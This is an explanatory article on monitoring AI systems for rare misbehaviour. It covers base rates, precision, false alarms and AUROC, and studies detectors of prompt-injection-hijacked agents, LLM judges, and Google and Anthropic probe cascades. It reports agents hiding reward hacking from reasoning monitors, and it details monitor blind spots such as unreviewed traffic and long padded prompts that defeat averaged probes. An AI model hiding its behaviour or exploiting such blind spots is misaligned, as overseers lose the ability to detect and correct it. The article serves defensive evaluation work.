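# Monitoring AI systems for rare behaviour: false alarms, base rates and estimates of prevalence

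## What an alarm means when the behaviour is rare

AI companies and outside research groups run automated checks for rare behaviour in AI systems, such as a chatbot giving a harmful reply, a model deceiving its user, or an AI agent (a model that carries out a task by itself, with tools like a command line) doing something nobody authorised. A *monitor* is any system that reads an AI system's inputs, outputs, reasoning, actions or internal activity and flags a target behaviour.

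When a behaviour is rare, most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if the monitor seldom makes mistakes. A monitor that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a hundred looks accurate in a test. In live traffic, however, nearly every conversation is harmless, so the false alarms far outnumber the real cases. The number of alarms is then a poor guide to how often the behaviour occurs. Doctors who screen for uncommon diseases and engineers who watch computer networks for break-ins met this problem decades ago.

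### What monitors read

The easiest monitor to set up is an *LLM judge*. This is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, prompted to label or score an AI system's behaviour. It reads text, which may include the conversation, a log of an agent's actions, and the chain of thought (the reasoning that some models write out before they answer). A trained classifier can read the same text, but its developers fit it to labelled examples instead of describing the behaviour in a prompt. A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers that the network computes internally as it processes text. Probes need little extra computation because the model produces the activations anyway.

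To build a collection of incident reports, researchers gather posts or complaints in which people describe what an AI system did, then sort them by some rule, sometimes with an LLM judge. The collection covers only what somebody noticed and chose to write down.

Developers often combine these methods in stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. The reviewer reads an agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* (2026), and the automated investigation compares the transcript with outside evidence such as network logs. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) describes similar cascades built by Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with probes first and then a language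 model.

Some target behaviours can be observed directly, such as an agent deleting a file. Others are *internal events*, states inside the model that may not show in its output, such as an intention to deceive. *Misalignment classifiers*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, says that the label "intentionally misaligned" refers to an agent's beliefs and desires, and treats the label as shorthand for predictions about future behaviour. The chain of thought doesn't always reveal such states. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI has observed agents that kept exploiting their training rewards while hiding this in their reasoning.

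Probes are meant to detect such states directly. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect a clear internal signal accompanying reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating on a task. Anyone who trains or tests a probe still needs examples labelled by some other method, and those are hard to get for an internal event.

### Four outcomes and the rates they define

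Suppose a developer runs a monitor over a million conversations, and the target behaviour occurs in 1 of every 10,000. That makes 100 true cases and 999,900 harmless ones. The monitor flags 99% of the true cases and 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Behaviour occurred | Behaviour did not occur | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 99 true alarms | 9,999 false alarms | 10,098 |
| **No alarm** | 1 missed case | 989,901 correct silences | 989,902 |
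| **Total** | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

*Prevalence*, or the base rate, is the true share of cases in which the behaviour occurs, here 100 in a million, or 0.01%. *Sensitivity*, which machine-learning papers usually call recall, is the share of those cases that the monitor flags, here 99 of 100. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 9,999 of 999,900, or 1%. (Specificity is one minus this rate.) *Precision* is the share of flagged cases in which the behaviour did occur, here 99 of 10,098, or just under 1%.

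Sensitivity and the false-positive rate are each calculated from a single column of the table, so a researcher can measure them on a test set with any mixture of true and harmless cases. Precision is calculated from both columns, so it changes whenever the mixture changes. This monitor would have a precision of 99% on a test set split half and half, 50% at a prevalence of 1%, and 9% at a prevalence of 1 in 1,000.

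Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. Bulgakov and Turchin (2026), in *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction*, point out that a classifier that always predicts the common outcome has an accuracy of one minus the prevalence of the rare one. The monitor in the table classifies about 99% of the million conversations correctly, but a monitor that never raised an alarm would be correct on about 99.99% of them.

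Most monitors produce a score, and the developer sets a *threshold* above which the score triggers an alarm. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more true cases. The same trade-off often appears when different monitors are compared. In *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of LLM-based monitors, the models that missed more misbehaviour often raised fewer false alarms, which is why the benchmark lists the two error rates separately.

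A badly chosen threshold can also make a good monitor look bad when the monitor is judged by a single pair of error rates. *If you're presenting a classifier that detects misalignment*, a LessWrong post on such metrics, describes the usual solution, which is to plot sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. This plot is called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it, the *AUROC*, equals the probability that the monitor scores a random true case above a random harmless one. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect separation, and it does not depend on prevalence.

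That independence makes AUROC convenient for comparing monitors across test sets, but a poor guide to rare behaviour. A monitor that scores 1% of harmless conversations above every true case, and the other 99% below every true case, has an AUROC of 0.99. In the worked example, any threshold low enough to catch a single true case also flags 9,999 harmless conversations, so precision cannot exceed 1%. A second monitor might score half of the true cases above every harmless conversation and scatter the rest at random among the harmless ones. Its AUROC is only 0.75, but a high threshold gives 50 true alarms and no false ones. When the behaviour is rare, only the far left edge of the ROC curve matters, where the false-positive rate is close to zero, and AUROC averages over the whole curve.

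### Bayes' rule for alarms

Bayes' rule gives precision for any combination of rates. True alarms make up a share of all conversations equal to prevalence times sensitivity. False alarms make up a share equal to one minus prevalence, times the false-positive rate. Precision is the share of true alarms divided by the share of all alarms:

precision = (prevalence × sensitivity) / (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate)

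In the example, precision (the share of alarms that are correct) is 0.0001 × 0.99 divided by (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.01), or 0.0098. Bulgakov and Turchin note that precision falls towards zero as prevalence does, unless the false-positive rate is extremely small.

The same rule is easier to use as odds, the ratio of true cases to harmless ones:

odds after an alarm = odds before the alarm × (sensitivity / false-positive rate)

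Before the alarm, the odds that the behaviour is present are 1 to 9,999. The monitor's sensitivity is 99 times its false-positive rate, so an alarm multiplies the odds by 99, to 1 to 101. An alarm is strong evidence by most standards, but the behaviour is still unlikely because the initial odds were so long. A second alarm from an independent monitor with the same error rates would multiply the odds by 99 again and bring them to about even, though two monitors that flag the same harmless text are not independent.

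For a single monitor to reach 50% precision, its sensitivity must be 9,999 times its false-positive rate. At 99% sensitivity, this requires a false-positive rate of about 0.0099%, or roughly 1 in 10,000. The monitor would then raise 99 false alarms and 99 true ones. For 90% precision, the false-positive rate must fall to about 0.0011%. Each tenfold cut in that rate improves the odds that an alarm is true tenfold. Raising sensitivity can't achieve the same improvement because sensitivity can't exceed 100%. A monitor that caught all 100 cases but kept its 1% false-positive rate would gain only one true alarm, and its precision would still be about 1%.

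Few benchmarks test monitors under conditions close to these. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for predictive monitoring of language models, adjusts for the base rate and reports precision at an assumed prevalence of 8%. It calls a monitor informative if it misses no more than 25% of true cases and has a precision of at least 70%, and it concludes that none of the models it tested strikes the balance needed for reliable deployment. A monitor that only just met both thresholds would have a false-positive rate of about 2.8%. If the behaviour occurred in 1 of 10,000 cases, about one in 370 of that monitor's alarms would be true. The 8% is a rate of malicious queries by users, which *PreAct-Bench* uses as the closest available proxy for the rate of misbehaviour by models.

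### Axelsson and the cost of false alarms

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied this reasoning to computer security. It opened with a medical test that has the same rates as the monitor above. The test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and the disease affects one person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. People tend to guess far higher because they ignore the disease's prevalence, an error known as the base-rate fallacy.

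He then turned to intrusion detection systems, which read a computer network's logs and raise an alarm at signs of a break-in. His imaginary site had a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users, and it produced a million log entries, or audit records, a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. The prevalence was therefore 20 records in a million, or 2 in 100,000.

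Axelsson treated each group of ten records as one event, so the site had 100,000 events a day, two of which were intrusions. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the detector raises about 100 false alarms a day and at most two true ones, a precision of about 2%. With a rate of 1 in 100,000, it raises about one false alarm a day. Precision is then 66% if the detector catches every intrusion and 58% if it catches only 70% of them. Missing 30% of intrusions therefore lowers precision by only eight percentage points, whereas a hundredfold rise in the false-positive rate makes nearly all the alarms false. Axelsson concluded that false alarms are the limiting factor. He argued that a designer should judge the false-positive rate against the number of intrusions the site can expect, not the number of harmless events.

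The other half of his argument concerned the person who answers the alarms. He assumed that the site had one security officer, who also had other duties. A hundred alarms a day might be manageable, but he believed that an officer who found almost all of them false would soon ignore every one. Nobody had run experiments on this in computer security, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships. These seemed to indicate that most people lose faith in a device well before half of its alarms are false. This part of his argument is plausible, but it depends on security officers reacting to false alarms as those operators did.

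The longer 2000 version of Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* compares his requirement with published tests of real detectors. Several had false-positive rates between ten and a thousand times too high. He estimated that between one in ten and one in a thousand of their alarms would be real. The best detectors, including one that searched for known attack signatures, came close to meeting the requirement.

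In an evaluation for DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, sensitivity fell sharply when the attacks were new to the detectors, but false alarms did not increase. Axelsson distrusted the false-alarm result because he suspected that the testers had varied the attacks but not the harmless background traffic. If so, the test did not measure how the detectors would handle unfamiliar but innocent activity. The same concern applies to monitors of AI systems, because a false-positive rate depends on the traffic as well as the monitor. It rises when the traffic contains many *hard negatives*, harmless cases that resemble the target behaviour.

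Axelsson called his probabilities subjective, so the exact figures are best treated as rough. But his conclusion holds even if they are quite far off. With ten times as many intrusions, the detector would still need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 10,000 to reach the same precision. His choice of unit is a bigger concern. He fixed it at ten records and said that a fuller study would need different units for different attacks.

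Developers can report false alarm rates that differ a hundredfold for the same AI agent monitor, depending on whether they count individual steps or whole runs. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines the risk of a false alarm over a whole sequence, as the probability that the monitor raises an alarm at any step of a safe sequence. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.01% of steps and its errors are independent, about 1% of harmless 100-step runs will set off an alarm.

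OpenAI faces a version of the officer's problem. False alarms prevent it from paging staff around the clock for every workload, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026). Only alerts from the training of its most advanced models can page staff at any hour. Alerts from other traffic reach people during working hours, and paging is switched off for the company's internal use of Codex, its coding agent.

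### Whether an alarm is true, and how common the behaviour is

A security team that receives an alarm wants to know whether the alarm is true. A researcher comparing two models, or a regulator deciding how much a risk matters, wants to know how common the behaviour is. The same monitor is often used for both purposes, and it can work well for one but fail at the other.

The monitor in the worked example is close to useless to a security team unless something else filters its 10,098 alarms. Its raw count also overstates how common the behaviour is. The monitor flags 1.01% of conversations, the *apparent prevalence*, when the true prevalence is 0.01%. An analyst who knew the false-positive rate exactly could subtract the 9,999 expected false alarms and find that 99 were true, but not which ones. This estimate is very sensitive to errors in the assumed rate. If the real rate were 0.98% and the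 analyst believed it was 1%, the subtraction would give minus 101 cases.

A stricter monitor can undercount the behaviour instead. If it catches only 20 of the 100 true cases and raises one false alarm in the million conversations, nearly every alarm is worth acting on, but the total of 21 alarms is only about a fifth of the true number of cases. Nobody can correct that count without an estimate of the monitor's sensitivity.

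OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents may be of this strict kind. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the company ran a monitor on tens of millions of agent runs over five months, and that about 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests by staff. If a conversation corresponds roughly to a run, that is at most 1 in 10,000. The false-positive rate at that level of severity therefore cannot be much above 0.01%, even if every alert was false, which shows that a monitor can reach the low rate needed for rare behaviour. It is much less clear how many cases the monitor missed. It flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, but employees report only what they notice, and they would tend to overlook subtle deception.

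The absence of an alarm is weak evidence too. Axelsson described this as the base-rate fallacy in reverse, because when intrusions are rare, the absence of an alarm is almost always correct, whatever the detector's sensitivity. In the worked example, all but one of the 989,902 unflagged conversations are harmless. If the monitor had flagged nothing, 99.99% of the unflagged conversations would still be harmless.

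To find out what a monitor misses, somebody has to review traffic it did not flag. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI tunes its probes to catch as much as possible, accepting false alarms as a result, and also sends a random 5% of the activity they don't flag to the next layer. This approach is sound, but difficult when the behaviour is rare. Suppose the monitor in the example had a sensitivity of only 50% and missed 50 cases. A 5% sample of the unflagged conversations would contain two or three of them among about 49,500. A reviewer with a 1% false-positive rate would flag those along with nearly 500 harmless conversations. Sampling also can't detect cases in traffic that never enters the system. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that tested an earlier version of OpenAI's monitoring, found that about 10% of the Codex traffic due for monitoring may have gone unreviewed between May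 and July 2026, according to Diario TI.

A researcher can often check a single incident report closely, by reading the transcript or asking the person who posted it. But they can't calculate how often the behaviour occurs from a collection of such reports, because it doesn't include a count of the conversations in which nothing happened.

Comparisons over time need the most care. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* cautions that its measurements depend on the work its models are given and on the failures its monitors can detect, and that changes in users and tasks complicate comparisons between models. In the worked example, total alarms would rise from 10,098 to 10,196, about 1%, if the behaviour became twice as common. They would rise by about 10% if the behaviour stayed just as rare but a change in what users asked for moved the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.1%.

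## Detectors of hijacked AI agents and their false alerts

An attacker can hijack an AI agent by planting text in the email, web pages or files it reads, if the agent takes that text for an instruction and acts on it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. A hijacked agent has to act through its tools, such as a mail client or a payment service, so a log of its tool calls is an obvious place to look for evidence. Researchers have built many monitors that read such logs, and they usually call these monitors detectors and their alarms alerts.

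Published tests of these monitors bear little resemblance to live traffic. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. In the test sets that also included normal cases, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of cases. None of the evaluations varied that share. The audit relied on targeted searches, so it may have missed better tests. The researchers then ran several monitors and calculated how reliable the alarms would be if attackers had hijacked only 1% to 10% of runs.

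### The runs and the monitors

Most of these tests use the dataset from *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026). It contains 12,536 synthetic agent runs in email, banking, web browsing, coding and medical records, all written by one language model, Llama 3.3 70B. The hijack succeeds in 5,536 runs. Another 4,000 are ordinary harmless runs, and 1,500 are failed attacks, in which the agent sees the planted instruction and refuses to follow it. The last 1,500 are hard negatives, harmless runs that resemble hijacks. For example, a colleague might ask the agent to forward a report to the company's own audit address, or the agent might have a genuine invoice to pay.

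The model wrote each run to fit a label chosen in advance. An LLM judge then screened the runs, and people checked 1,200 of them by hand. The judge misclassified the hard negatives, so Pinjari and Saint-Germain don't regard it as a reliable check on the labels. A companion paper, *DriftNet* (2026), estimates that 99.6% of the labels are correct. That is accurate enough to measure a false-positive rate of 20%, but not a rate of 1 in 10,000, because the mislabelled runs would outnumber the real false alarms.

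Abbasi and colleagues trained several monitors on this dataset. Their *behaviour model* is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and turns the total into a probability. It uses ten features of a run, such as its length and the share of tool calls that send or change something. A *combined model* uses these features plus the number of times the agent called each tool. A *sequence model*, a small neural network, reads the tool calls in order. A *word-frequency model* reads the full text of the run, including any planted instruction. They also rebuilt the architecture of *DriftNet*, which converts the text of each step into a list of numbers and scores the sequence.

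Abbasi and colleagues tested one existing monitor, AlignmentCheck, which Meta had released as part of a set of security tools. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) describe it as experimental in *LlamaFirewall*. AlignmentCheck shows a language model the user's request and what the agent has done so far, and the model judges whether the newest action serves some other aim. One flagged step flags the whole run. Abbasi and colleagues ran AlignmentCheck's prompt on Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 5.5, neither of which is Meta's default, and left out the input filter that Meta pairs with it. Their results therefore apply to the prompt, not to Meta's complete product.

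### From a balanced test to a 2% attack rate

The main test used 831 hijacked runs, 600 ordinary harmless runs and 225 hard negatives, so about half the cases were attacks. For each trained monitor, the researchers set the threshold at the score that flagged 80% of the hijacked runs in the training data, and they never adjusted it on the test data. Choosing the threshold from the test results would overstate the monitor's performance, because it requires labels that a security team would not have.

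They then measured each monitor's sensitivity and false-positive rate on the test set and put both into Bayes' rule with a prevalence they chose. The combined model flagged 77.1% of hijacked runs and 19.2% of harmless ones. At a prevalence of 2%, it would flag about 15 of the 20 hijacked runs in every 1,000 and 188 of the 980 harmless ones. Its precision would therefore be 7.6%, with 12.2 false alarms for every true one. If attackers hijacked one run in 1,000, precision would fall to 0.40%, or one true alarm in 250.

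AlignmentCheck does not need a threshold because it gives a yes-or-no verdict. With Llama 3.3, it flagged 84.7% of hijacked runs and 22.1% of harmless ones. At a prevalence of 2%, this implies:

precision = (0.02 × 0.847) / (0.02 × 0.847 + 0.98 × 0.221) = 0.0169 / 0.2335 = 0.073

About 93% of the detector's alarms would be false, probably in large part because it flags a whole run if it flags any single step. Runs average between five and six steps, so if errors were independent, a false-positive rate of about 4% per step would be enough to flag 22% of harmless runs.

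| Monitor | AUROC | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% | Average precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour model | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% | 0.152 |
| Combined model | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% | 0.232 |
| Sequence model | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% | 0.382 |
| Word-frequency model | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | 100% | 0.984 |
| AlignmentCheck, Llama 3.3 | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% | 0.089 |
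| AlignmentCheck, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% | 0.072 |

The sequence model does better than the combined model, but its precision would still be only 23.8%, so more than three-quarters of its alarms would be false. Its threshold was meant to catch 80% of hijacked runs, but it caught only 68.2% of those in the test, probably because the model had learned details of the training runs that did not recur in the test. A lower threshold would bring its sensitivity back up, but would also produce more false alarms and reduce its precision further.

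The monitors ended up at different sensitivities, so comparing them at a single threshold is not quite fair. A *precision-recall curve* plots precision against sensitivity at every threshold. The last column of the table gives each monitor's *average precision*, which is the mean precision on this curve as sensitivity rises from 0 to 100%. The researchers adjusted each precision to a prevalence of 2% before averaging. At that prevalence, a monitor that scores runs at random has an average precision of about 0.02.

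AUROC and average precision can rank monitors differently. AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 has a slightly higher AUROC than the behaviour model (0.856 against 0.830), but its average precision is much lower (0.089 against 0.152). The behaviour model is better at high scores, where a security team would have to set its alert threshold if hijacks were rare.

Meta's own tests contain a more extreme case. Chennabasappa and colleagues compared old and new versions of PromptGuard, a small classifier that looks for attempts to override a model's instructions. On English prompts, the old version had a slightly higher AUROC than the larger of the two new models (0.987 against 0.98). But with the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the old version caught 21.2% of attacks and the new one caught 97.5%. If 2% of prompts were attacks, the precision would be about 30% for the old version and 67%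 for the new one. The benchmark is private and Meta built it, so outsiders can't check the absolute figures.

### Why reweighting beats discarding cases

Using all the available hijacked runs gives a more precise estimate of a monitor's sensitivity than using a test set built to match a prevalence of 2%. With 825 harmless runs, such a test set would include only 17 of the 831 hijacked runs. If the true sensitivity were 77%, the usual 95% margin of error would be about 20 percentage points either way with 17 hijacked runs and about 3 points with all 831.

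With reweighting, both error rates are estimated from the full sample, and the prevalence is put into the formula afterwards. In an earlier version of their study, Abbasi and colleagues instead discarded hijacked runs to lower the prevalence, and the interval for the combined model at 2% prevalence was 2.46 times as wide as with reweighting. Discarding runs also limits how low a prevalence researchers can test, because at 0.1% a sample with 825 harmless runs would have to contain less than one attack.

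The method relies on hijacked runs and harmless runs each looking the same in live traffic as in the test. Changing the prevalence in the formula changes the share of runs that are harmless, but not what kind of harmless runs they are.

### The make-up of the harmless cases

The combined model's 19.2% false-positive rate is an average over two quite different groups. It flagged 11.8% of the ordinary harmless runs and 38.7% of the hard negatives, which made up 27% of the harmless test runs. With the same threshold and the same 2% prevalence, its precision depends heavily on that share:

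| Harmless runs in the traffic | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary runs only | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| 27% hard negatives, as in the test | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Hard negatives only | 38.7% | 3.9% |

The threefold drop from the top row to the bottom row is as large as the drop that would occur if all the harmless runs stayed ordinary and prevalence fell from 2% to about 0.6%. Most security teams don't know the prevalence of attacks in their own traffic or what share of their harmless runs are ordinary. A company whose staff often use an agent to forward invoices and reset passwords could see far more false alarms than another company with the same monitor and the same rate of attack.

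People can reasonably disagree about whether flagging a failed attack is a mistake. The dataset counts the run as harmless because the agent did nothing wrong, but a security team may well want to know that somebody tried. The combined model flagged 21.8% of failed attacks. The main precision figures exclude these runs, which could be common in practice. In a second dataset used by Abbasi and colleagues, made of recorded runs by real models, failed attacks outnumbered successful ones by more than two to one. AlignmentCheck flagged 21.2% of the failed attacks in this dataset with Llama 3.3 and 6.3% with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

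Sensitivity also depends on the mixture of cases. When Pinjari and Saint-Germain ran a simple classifier on their dataset, it caught 55.4% of attacks overall. It caught 88.0% of the runs in which the agent served the attacker from the hijack to the end, but only 23.1% of those in which the agent carried on with its task and took one hostile action later, and 8.2% of those in which the agent complied briefly and then recovered. The overall figure therefore mostly reflects how many runs of each kind the dataset contains. Pinjari and Saint-Germain recommend reporting false-positive rates separately for ordinary runs, failed attacks and hard negatives, since monitors fail on them for different reasons.

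### New tools and a second dataset

Thresholds can also fail when an agent starts using unfamiliar tools. Abbasi and colleagues tested this by hiding tool names from their trained monitors. With every name hidden, the combined model's false-positive rate rose from 19.2% to 65.7% and the sequence model's from 4.5% to 73.7%. At a prevalence of 2%, fewer than 3% of the sequence model's alerts would then be correct, even if it caught every hijack. The sequence model also went from being the best of the three simplest monitors to the worst.

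The cause was the sequence model's placeholder for unknown tools. No unknown tool appeared in the training data, so the placeholder's effect on the score was arbitrary. Hiding 20% of tool names at random during training largely fixed this and kept the false-positive rate between 5% and 7%. This fix doesn't solve the threshold problem in general. The rebuilt *DriftNet* architecture has no such placeholder, yet in three of the five domains, leaving the domain out of training raised the false-positive rate there from 0.1% to between 4.6% and 10.6%.

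Abbasi and colleagues also tested the monitors on a second, harder dataset of 2,294 hijacked and 392 harmless runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which real models carry out tasks while researchers try to hijack them. The monitors trained on the synthetic runs all did about as well as chance (AUROC between 0.47 and 0.52), including the word-frequency model, which had looked almost perfect.

Its near-perfect score came largely from how the synthetic runs were written. The word "2026" appeared in 74% of harmless training runs but only 5% of hijacked ones. AgentDojo has the same weakness, since at least one of five stock phrases appeared in 99.6% of its hijacked runs and in none of its harmless ones. A monitor that does very well on either benchmark may have learned the habits of whoever produced the data. This is a good reason to distrust the one row of the earlier table where false alarms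 seem to be solved.

AlignmentCheck, which was not trained on either dataset, did generalise. Its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.930 with Llama 3.3 and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5, but these figures may be optimistic because Meta had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo. With Llama 3.3, it flagged 90.0% of hijacked runs and 17.3% of harmless ones. If 2% of runs were hijacked, these rates would give a precision of 9.6%.

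With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the monitor flagged 88.3% of hijacked runs and 3.8% of harmless ones, for a precision of 32%. Some of the false alarms were cases where Claude declined to answer, which the researchers counted as flags because the released code treats unreadable answers that way. This is still the study's most encouraging result for a monitor that someone might deploy. But the same model and prompt flagged 31.3% of harmless runs in the synthetic dataset, where precision was only 5.4%. A security team would have to measure the false-positive rate on its own traffic before relying on either figure.

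The 2% prevalence is an assumed value. Abbasi and colleagues chose a range of 1% to 10%, basing the lower end on the size of their test sets, and had no measurement of how often attackers hijack agents in practice. If the real rate is well below 1%, every precision figure in this study is too high.

### LLM judges on other kinds of misbehaviour

AlignmentCheck is an LLM judge, and its high false-positive rate is not unusual. *AutoMonitor-Bench* tested 22 language models as judges on 3,010 cases of question answering, coding and reasoning. Each case of misbehaviour is paired with a good, harmless answer to the same request. Models with lower miss rates (one minus sensitivity) tended to have higher false-alarm rates (false-positive rates), but the correlation across the 22 models was only moderate, at −0.54, and some models were worse than others on both measures.

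The benchmark also compared a prompt that asked the judge for only a verdict with one that asked it to name the kind of misbehaviour, rate its severity and quote evidence for it. The precision figures in the table below were calculated using Bayes' rule at a prevalence of 2%.

| Judge | Miss rate: verdict only / with evidence | False-alarm rate: verdict only / with evidence | Precision at 2%: verdict only / with evidence |
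|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% / 7% | 36% / 58% | 4.6% / 3.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% / 25% | 32% / 50% | 3.9% / 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% / 13% | 41% / 53% | 4.0% / 3.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% / 20% | 39% / 36% | 3.5% / 4.3% |

Three of the four judges raised many more false alarms when they had to quote evidence, even though the prompt also instructed them to be conservative and to report nothing if the evidence was insufficient. *AutoMonitor-Bench* suggests that asking for evidence encourages a judge to over-interpret text that is easy to quote. That is plausible, but the longer prompt changed several things at once, so the request for evidence may not be the only cause. Qwen3-14B improved on both measures, so the effect has to be checked for each model.

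The same judges would probably have lower false-alarm rates on everyday traffic. Every response in the harmless half of the benchmark answers a request that also produced misbehaviour, and many of those requests were harmful or contained a deliberate temptation to cheat. The harmless responses are therefore closer to hard negatives than to ordinary conversations. The four judges are also older models, and newer ones may do better.

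The monitors in *PreAct-Bench* read the innocent-looking early steps of a plan and predict whether it will end in something unethical. At the benchmark's assumed prevalence of 8%, GPT-5.4 had a precision of 100% but missed 31% of the unethical plans. Gemma 3 27B missed 14%, but its precision was only 35%.

The assumed prevalence of 8% is poorly supported. It is a rate of malicious messages from users, and there is no particular reason to expect plans with a concealed unethical aim to be equally common. Precision depends heavily on this assumption. Qwen3-30B, run without its reasoning mode, missed 27% of unethical plans and had a precision of 89% at 8% prevalence, which implies a false-positive rate of about 0.8%. At the same error rates, its precision would be about 66% at a prevalence of 2% and 9% at 0.1%.

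Precision here depends on the kind of harmless case too. Qwen3-8B, also without reasoning, caught roughly two-thirds of the unethical plans in both politics and law, but it wrongly flagged about 17% of the ethical plans in politics and only 2% of those in law. With 8% of plans unethical, its precision was therefore 26% in politics and 73% in law.

### What a test report should state

A report on a monitor for rare behaviour should give its sensitivity at a fixed, low false-positive rate, as Meta did for PromptGuard. The right rate depends on how rare the behaviour is. For half of its alarms to be true, a monitor with 80% sensitivity needs a false-positive rate of about 1.6% if the prevalence is 2%, and about 0.08% if the prevalence is 0.1%. The developer should choose the threshold without looking at the test data, then report the false-positive rate it produces on that data. If the monitor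 gives only a yes-or-no verdict, the report should give its false-positive and false-negative rates.

A report on a monitor should also state precision at several named prevalences and say where those prevalences come from. Abbasi and colleagues recommend a range such as 1% to 10%, along with average precision adjusted to the same prevalences. The range should extend lower for behaviour that may be much rarer. The report can also include AUROC as a measure of how well the monitor ranks cases, but AUROC can't replace these figures.

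Every precision figure should come with a description of the harmless cases, including at least the share that are hard negatives, the false-positive rate for each kind, and whether failed attacks count as harmless. Sensitivity should likewise be reported for each kind of attack. It also takes little effort to test a simple word-frequency model on the same data. If it scores very high, the two classes may differ in wording for reasons unrelated to the behaviour.

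Finally, the report should give intervals, calculated from the full test set. Runs of the same task tend to be similar, so Abbasi and colleagues calculated their AgentDojo intervals by resampling whole groups of runs that shared a task. Treating such runs as independent would usually make the intervals too narrow. The number of harmless cases matters most when false alarms are few. The word-frequency model raised no false alarms on 825 harmless runs, but its true false-positive rate on runs of that kind could still be as high as 0.4%. At a prevalence of 0.1%, its precision would then be about 15%.

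## Many monitors on live traffic at Google and Anthropic

Abbasi and colleagues tested their monitors one at a time on stored runs. Google and Anthropic have to monitor live traffic for users who want help with a cyberattack or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such a monitor runs on every conversation, so it must use little compute, and nearly all the conversations are harmless. Both companies therefore use cascades in which a probe passes a small share of the traffic to a language model.

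### How a probe scores a conversation

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each layer produces a list of activations for each token. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes at Google DeepMind to spot requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes read the activations from one layer near the middle of the model.

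The simplest design is a linear probe. It multiplies each of a token's activations by a learned weight and adds up the results, which gives the token a score:

token score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

Here the x's are the token's activations and the w's are the weights. The probe then pools the token scores into one score for the whole prompt, usually by averaging them, and raises an alarm if the pooled score is above a threshold. Training adjusts the weights until labelled attacks score high and labelled harmless prompts score low. Kramár and colleagues used about 2,000 attacks and 1,200 harmless prompts. Probes for deception work the same way, but their labels are much harder to get.

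The choice of pooling matters most when a prompt is long. For example, if 30 of a prompt's 100 tokens score +5 and the other 70 score −1, the average is +0.8, which is above a threshold of zero. If the user then pastes in 900,000 tokens of ordinary code, each scoring −1, the average falls almost to −1 and the probe no longer raises an alarm. A probe that takes the highest token score would still return +5, but any of the 900,000 extra tokens could also score high by accident.

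Several designs fall between these extremes. An *attention probe* learns how much each token should count and takes a weighted average. A *rolling-window probe* averages scores over short stretches of text and takes the highest average. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) averaged the scores of Anthropic's probe over 16 tokens at a time during training, so that a single odd token would not set off an alarm. The probe reads every layer of the model and updates its score as the model writes its reply.

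Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold separately, picking the one with the lowest weighted error on a validation set, which is a set of labelled prompts not used for training or testing. They gave false alarms on ordinary prompts a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5, and false alarms on hard negatives a weight of 2. Hard negatives here are harmless security questions, such as a request to explain how a famous breach worked.

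### Long prompts and the Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts only, because adding long ones made training 22 times as expensive. They then tested the probes on prompts padded with whole code repositories. The harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table gives the share of harmless prompts that each monitor flagged and the share of attacks it missed. The last row is for Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, used as an LLM judge.

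| Monitor | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short hard negatives flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 1.1% | 0.5% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0% | 10.1% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Highest-score probe, 20 heads | 1.1% | 82.1% | 6.0% | 9.5% | 0% |
| Rolling-window attention probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
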